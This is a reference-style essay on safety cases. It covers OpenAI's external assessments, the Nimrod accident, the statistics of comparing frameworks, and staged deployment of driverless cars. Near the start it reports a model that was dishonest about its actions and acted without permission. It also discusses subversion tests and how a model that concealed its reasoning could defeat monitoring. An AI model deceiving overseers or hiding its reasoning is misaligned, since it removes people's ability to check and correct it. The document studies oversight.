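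By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it does not show how many unsafe models would pass them.

OpenAI now relies on four layers of protection, but they may fail together, as separately written programs can. For example, a model that concealed its reasoning could defeat both alignment tests and monitoring.

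### Outside assessors

In earlier policies, companies said they intended to explore outside oversight, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will have access to models, source code, training data and staff.

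Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, because finding no subversion means little if nobody could have detected it. The fourth is open to doubt. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mentions a drop in how well people can monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

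The terms give Apollo some independence. As quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything based on conversations with employees, unless it can establish the finding independently. Its six-person team will work at OpenAI for four months, so its full results are unlikely before March 2027.

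Internal review also depends on staff feeling free to object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter after OpenAI dismissed them in October. They say the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their own account, but Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme.

OpenAI has since proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass set capability limits. InfoCom reports that the proposal leaves enforcement unresolved. The proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Perplexity also does not reflect where people will use the model or what harm a mistake could do there.

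None of the proposals and guidelines described here is a complete safety case for a released model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, so a complete one may exist, but no published case with an independent review has been confirmed. The argument by Feakins and colleagues is at stage 1 of the scale. OpenAI says it uses its safety cases in developing its products, which would put them at stage 3. The outside assessments could take them to a weak form of stage 4, like Aurora's, if the assessors examine the safety cases as well as the models.

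## What field experience would test the frameworks

A complete safety case for a general-purpose AI model would not show whether writing safety cases prevents accidents. There is little evidence either way even for machines without AI, and one of the best-documented examples is an aircraft whose safety case failed.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished in March 2005 with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

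Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Nimrod safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that killed the crew. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his finding that those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This informal "proven in use" argument did not account for the age of the aircraft, the RAF's heavier use of them since the late 1990s, or the fire risk added by the mid-air refuelling equipment.

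According to the executive summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had applied the method, and he still calls safety cases invaluable. But he found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally, and Lord Cullen had heard some of the same complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness told Cullen that audits tended to follow paper trails and seldom examined whether the safety case was adequate. If many organisations misuse a method in the same way, blaming its users does little to defend the method, because a framework has to work for the people who will use it.

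Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The proposals are sensible, but accident figures from before and after the Review could not show whether they work. The Review also led to a new independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to DE&S, the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation. Any improvement could be due to the regulator instead.

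In NASA-funded research, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, and reviewed methods for evaluating them. Their later *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017) reports many of the benefits that supporters claim. Researchers can use these examples and claims to decide what to test. To find out whether the benefits are real, they have to compare projects that used a safety case with similar projects that did not.

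### Why accident counts alone cannot compare frameworks

The obvious comparison is between the accident rates of systems built under two different frameworks. Suppose one framework leads to 0.10 serious events per system-year (one machine in use for one year), and a better one leads to 0.05. The amount of use needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 + 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.05)² = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 470 system-years

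The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is called its power. The square of their sum is 7.84. The 0.15 is the sum of the two rates and represents random variation, because the variance of a count of rare, independent events equals its expected value. The 0.05 is the difference the study is trying to detect. Because it is squared, small improvements take far more data to detect. Detecting a fall from 0.10 to 0.08 would take about 3,500 system-years in each group.

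At a rate of 0.10, each machine has a serious event about once a decade, which is far too often for most critical systems. Detecting a halving at lower rates still takes about 47 events in the worse group and 24 in the better one, so it requires more exposure. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles. Showing that a rival framework leads to twice that rate would take about 2.1 billion miles under each framework.

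The formula also treats every machine as independent, although a company's machines share software and management. Suppose each company contributes 47 machines for a year, and 5% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between companies. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + 46 × 0.05, or 3.3. Each group then needs about 33 companies instead of ten, and few of the industries covered in this reference have that many companies running comparable systems.

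No amount of data would remove the bias that arises when careful firms choose stricter frameworks. Suppose that a strict framework and a lenient one both have no effect, and that careful firms have 0.05 serious events per system-year while careless ones have 0.12. If careful firms own 80% of the systems under the strict framework and 30% of those under the lenient one, the average rates are 0.064 and 0.099. The strict framework would then appear to reduce serious events by 35%.

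Bias can also make a stricter framework look less effective than it is. Regulators may require it for the most dangerous systems, and firms that follow it may report events that others leave out. Assigning frameworks at random would remove the bias from the choice of framework, but not from differences in reporting. A regulator that already plans to introduce a new framework could, for example, choose by lot which firms adopt it a year before the others.

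### Records that can test a safety case sooner

A safety case also contains predictions that people can check long before enough accidents have occurred. The table lists records that would help check them. The exposure and monitor entries use synthetic data from Salako and Muhammad, and the others are hypothetical.

| Record | Question | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure by condition and software version | How much relevant experience is there? | Version 5.2, urban junctions with traffic lights, dry, daylight, 10–15 m/s: 50,000 monitor decisions |
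| Precursor events | How often does the system come close to causing harm? | Version 5.2: car passed 0.7 metres from a pedestrian; the safety case claims at least one metre |
| Field events matched to the safety case | Did the engineers foresee this, and how often did they expect it? | Hard braking for a reflection in a shop window: unnecessary braking is a listed hazard, but reflections are not a listed cause |
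| Monitor alarms and misses | Does the monitor intervene when it should, and only then? | Car at 14.5 m/s, object 20.9 metres ahead and getting closer at 7.3 m/s: monitor allowed the movement but should have intervened |
| Effects of updates | Did the new version make anything worse? | 100,000 miles on each version: 60 close passes with 5.2, 90 with 5.3 |

Exposure has to come first, because the other counts can't become rates without it, as happened with Cruise's crashes. The conditions also need sensible boundaries. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a car that speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second moves into a different category. Narrow categories keep unlike conditions apart but may contain too few events to analyse.

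Counting precursor events can greatly shorten a comparison. If close passes fall from ten to five per system-year, the formula above gives 4.7 system-years in each group instead of 470. That helps only if fewer close passes mean fewer injuries, and some precursors can mislead. A car that stopped detecting pedestrians would brake hard for them less often, so its hard-braking record would improve even though the car had become more dangerous. Researchers therefore need to check their chosen precursors against injuries wherever enough injuries have occurred.

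The most direct test of a framework is to match events against the safety case. A hazard that engineers missed, as with the prostate-cancer tool that marked too little tissue, points to a problem with the hazard analysis. A hazard they listed but failed to control, as with the Nimrod's fuel and hot pipes, points to a problem with decisions and follow-up. A hazard that occurs ten times as often as predicted suggests a faulty estimate. The match has to be specific, because an entry such as "collision with a pedestrian" would cover even accidents whose cause nobody had considered. It would be better for outsiders to do the matching, since the company has an interest in finding that it had foreseen everything.

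Companies may hesitate to revise a safety case in response to such findings. In their slides *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it needs updating after operation begins. They were working on safety performance indicators and ways to update the case during operation. Updates are useful, but the company must also keep the original predictions, because nobody can test them if it quietly rewrites them to fit events.

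The record for the monitor must show whether each error was a false alarm or a miss, because records that combine the two can make an assessor too confident. Salako and Muhammad's example has two false alarms and two misses in 50,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.008%. If real danger arose in only 40 of those decisions, the monitor would have missed it 5% of the time. The record therefore also needs to include the number of dangerous situations.

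Analysts have to decide what the monitor should have done. If it allowed a movement, the recording usually shows what happened next, but if it intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad describe one study that recorded simulated runs and replayed them with the monitor switched on, and another that modelled how a driverless car and the road users around it would have moved. They also cite a large American field trial of connected vehicles, which recorded sensor data ten times a second with matching video. Analysts then identified valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and correct silences. Such detailed records can therefore be collected outside the laboratory, although labelling them takes a lot of work.

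A company can measure the effect of an update by installing it on a randomly chosen half of its fleet. Both halves then drive in the same weather and traffic, and which version a car gets doesn't depend on how careful its operator is. In the table's example, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 60 against 90 only about 1.4% of the time. The company would have good reason to withdraw version 5.3 and look for the cause, even if nobody had been hurt.

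### Experiments on the frameworks themselves

Researchers can also test a framework without waiting for field data, by giving several independent teams the same system to assess. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has also found 60% of all the hazards, there are 40 in total, and the two teams together have missed four. They have probably missed more than that, because a hazard that one team finds hard to imagine is likely to be hard for the other too.

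Researchers could compare two frameworks by randomly assigning half the teams to each and counting how many known hazards each group finds. A research system such as SMIRK would suit this well, because nobody's safety depends on it. Researchers could use the same design to test Haddon-Cave's advice by including experienced operators in only some teams.

In another experiment, several assessors would judge the same safety case. If they disagree widely, approval depends on who reads it. The percentage of claims they agree on can be misleading, because some agreement occurs by chance. Two assessors who each accept 80% of the claims at random would agree on 68% of them, so 75% agreement would be only slightly better than chance.

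Researchers could test what assessors overlook by planting flaws in a safety case, for example by removing a hazard or inserting test results from an old software version. Suppose assessors find 12 of 20 seeded flaws and also report nine genuine ones. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as seeded ones, the case contains about 15 genuine flaws, and about six remain undiscovered. With only 20 seeded flaws, the true detection rate could be from 36% to 81%, so the number of genuine flaws could be roughly 11 to 25. The experiment should also include untouched cases, because an assessor who objects to everything would find every seeded flaw.

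Graydon (2015) surveyed the literature on writing assurance arguments in formal logic and suggested experiments to test whether this helps. Formal logic can eliminate certain errors, but fewer people can read it, so a more rigorous argument could receive less scrutiny. Only an experiment with readers can show which effect is larger.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for outside reviewers and reports a pilot on real AI systems, though without a comparison group. The framework sets out who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life and gives reviewers interview questions for each group, including users and the people the system affects. The reviewers then rate the work against a table of best practices and write a report with recommendations.

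The researchers applied this process to a tool that labels business documents at a large company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that different organisations can use the framework and that it is effective at finding problems specific to each system.

The pilot shows that outsiders can complete such a review and learn from it. But the outsiders were the framework's designers, and the experts gave their opinions without using the framework. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that ad hoc reviews might find similar problems. A fair comparison would give the same systems to equally skilled reviewers without the framework and count what each group found. Kim and colleagues do not claim that better processes cause better outcomes, and they call for larger and longer studies. On the scale used here, the pilot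 falls between stages 2 and 3, because the systems were real but the companies and agencies running them had not adopted the framework. Neither system resembles a train or a reactor, where missing one rare hazard could matter more than finding many ordinary problems.

### Growing a fleet in stages

Experiments can improve a framework, but a new system has to enter service before anyone has much experience with it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose increasing a system's exposure as it builds up a record of safe operation. Salako and Muhammad explain that the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower limit on the chance that the system will operate without failure over a given future distance. The company takes small risks at first, and each safe period supports a more confident prediction.

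A simplified example shows the reasoning. An assessor is 90% confident that a driverless car has no fault that could cause a fatal crash. If it does have such a fault, the assessor has no idea how often it would cause one. The fleet has driven 100,000 miles without a fatal crash, and the company wants to drive another 100,000. If x is the chance that a faulty fleet would have completed the first 100,000 miles without a fatal crash, the chance of completing the next 100,000 is

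(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

If x is close to zero, a faulty fleet would almost certainly have had a crash already, so this one is probably sound. If x is close to one, the fault causes crashes so rarely that the fleet will probably get through the next stage as well. The worst value is in between, at about 0.49, where the fleet has a 97.4% chance of getting through the next stage without a fatal crash. The risk is therefore at most 2.6%, however often the fault would cause a fatal crash.

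The limit depends on the size of the next stage compared with the total distance already driven:

| Next stage, relative to all driving so far | Highest chance of a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| One tenth as far | 0.4% |
| Equally far | 2.6% |
| Nine times as far | 7.1% |

A fleet that doubles its total distance at each stage would reach 102 million miles after ten doublings. Over the whole programme, the chance of at least one fatal crash could approach 10%, the same limit as for a launch at full size, because the assessor had a 10% doubt about the car from the start. Starting small exposes fewer people before the company discovers the fault. Suppose the fault causes one fatal crash per million miles, and the company takes three weeks after the first crash to stop the cars. Cruise's cars kept running for longer than that after the 2023 accident. In that time, a fleet driving ten million miles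 a month would have an average of about seven more fatal crashes, compared with 0.7 for a fleet driving one million.

Like the 3/p rule, the calculation assumes unchanged software and driving conditions, independent crashes and accurate records. It also assumes the assessor has good grounds for the initial 90% confidence. With only 50% confidence, the risk in a stage that doubles the total distance could be as high as 17%. If the car causes a fatal crash, the assessor was wrong to believe it had no such fault, and the company needs to repair the fault and justify a new level of confidence before it continues.

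Those conditions are hard to meet. A company that updates its software every month may have to start again each time, and companies usually expand from easy streets to difficult ones. Zhao and colleagues address the opposite move, showing how an assessor can use the knowledge that a car's new environment is less demanding. A company moving to harder streets could restart at a small scale there and keep driving as before elsewhere. Shadow mode can supply some of the evidence needed before the first stage.

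### Sharing experience

A company may take years to see a rare problem that its competitors have already encountered. Aviation shares such experience through the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, but not for crimes or accidents.

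People are more willing to describe their own mistakes when the report goes to an organisation that cannot punish them. Such reports can reveal a misleading display or a confusing procedure before anyone gets hurt. They cannot show how common the problem is, because reporting is voluntary and nobody records how many flights went well. They also omit errors that nobody notices, such as a tumour that both the software and the radiologist missed. For AI, confidential reports would therefore work best alongside automatic logs. The reports could be particularly useful to engineers who know that a hazard is unresolved but cannot get their managers to act.

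The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, plans to gather experience before it makes its rules for autonomous ships binding. In May 2026, it adopted a safety code for large autonomous cargo ships in international trade (IMO, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July and will remain voluntary for at least two years. According to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*, these ships must be as safe as conventional ones, and results from an "experience-building phase" will be used to write a mandatory code.

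The plan is sensible, but the IMO had not designed the phase when the code took effect. The *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* explains that a working group ran out of time to discuss it. The committee invited proposals for its December session, where the group was due to develop a framework, a reporting template and specifications for a shared data repository. Ships could therefore have operated under the code for five months before the committee decided which data they should record. Any details they did not record in that time may be impossible to recover.

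Japan has suggested a standard feedback form, and the autonomous shipping association One Sea wants standardised data collection with strict deadlines. Some delegations want to keep the reporting burden low, and others point out that many developing countries lack the expertise to oversee such ships. The road map calls for the IMO to adopt the mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. One view in the committee was that the 2030 target should not come before the quality of the rules.

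The small number of ships is a good reason not to rush. Japan's current trials use four vessels, which would accumulate only 16 ship-years in four years. Even 50 ships would accumulate only 200. By the 3/p rule, 200 ship-years without a serious accident would support a claim of less than one such accident in 67 ship-years. Accident reports alone would be as uninformative about risk as the FDA's incident database. The committee will learn much more if the template also covers near misses, time spent in each mode of operation, and the hazards that each ship's designers had predicted. With that data, the phase could bring the code to stage 5 of the scale.

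Companies have understandable reasons to keep such records private, since detailed logs can reveal how a system works and where it is weak. A fair test can allow some of this secrecy. Before each release, a company could give a regulator its predicted rates in confidence, and the regulator could later publish how they compared with the outcomes. A neutral body could also pool near misses from several companies and remove the companies' names, as NASA does for pilots. In an industry with only two or three companies, though, readers may easily guess which one a report describes.

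Liability is harder to deal with. A log that links an injury to a known, unresolved hazard would be valuable evidence for the injured person, so a company may prefer vague records. Shielding all safety data from the courts would encourage openness but could prevent victims from proving their case. Protecting near-miss reports while leaving accident records open to the courts seems a reasonable compromise, though some companies would still worry that their reports would later help show they knew of a danger.

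The cost depends mainly on how much people have to check by hand. At ten decisions a second, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in 83 minutes, so nobody can review them all. Random samples would find few misses. If one decision in 25,000 is a miss, a sample of 1,000 has only a 4% chance of containing one. It would be cheaper to review every alarm and every close pass measured by separate sensors, plus a small random sample to look for problems that neither method catches. The Nimrod safety case cost over £400,000 and did not prevent the fire, so companies might fund some of this checking by writing shorter safety cases.
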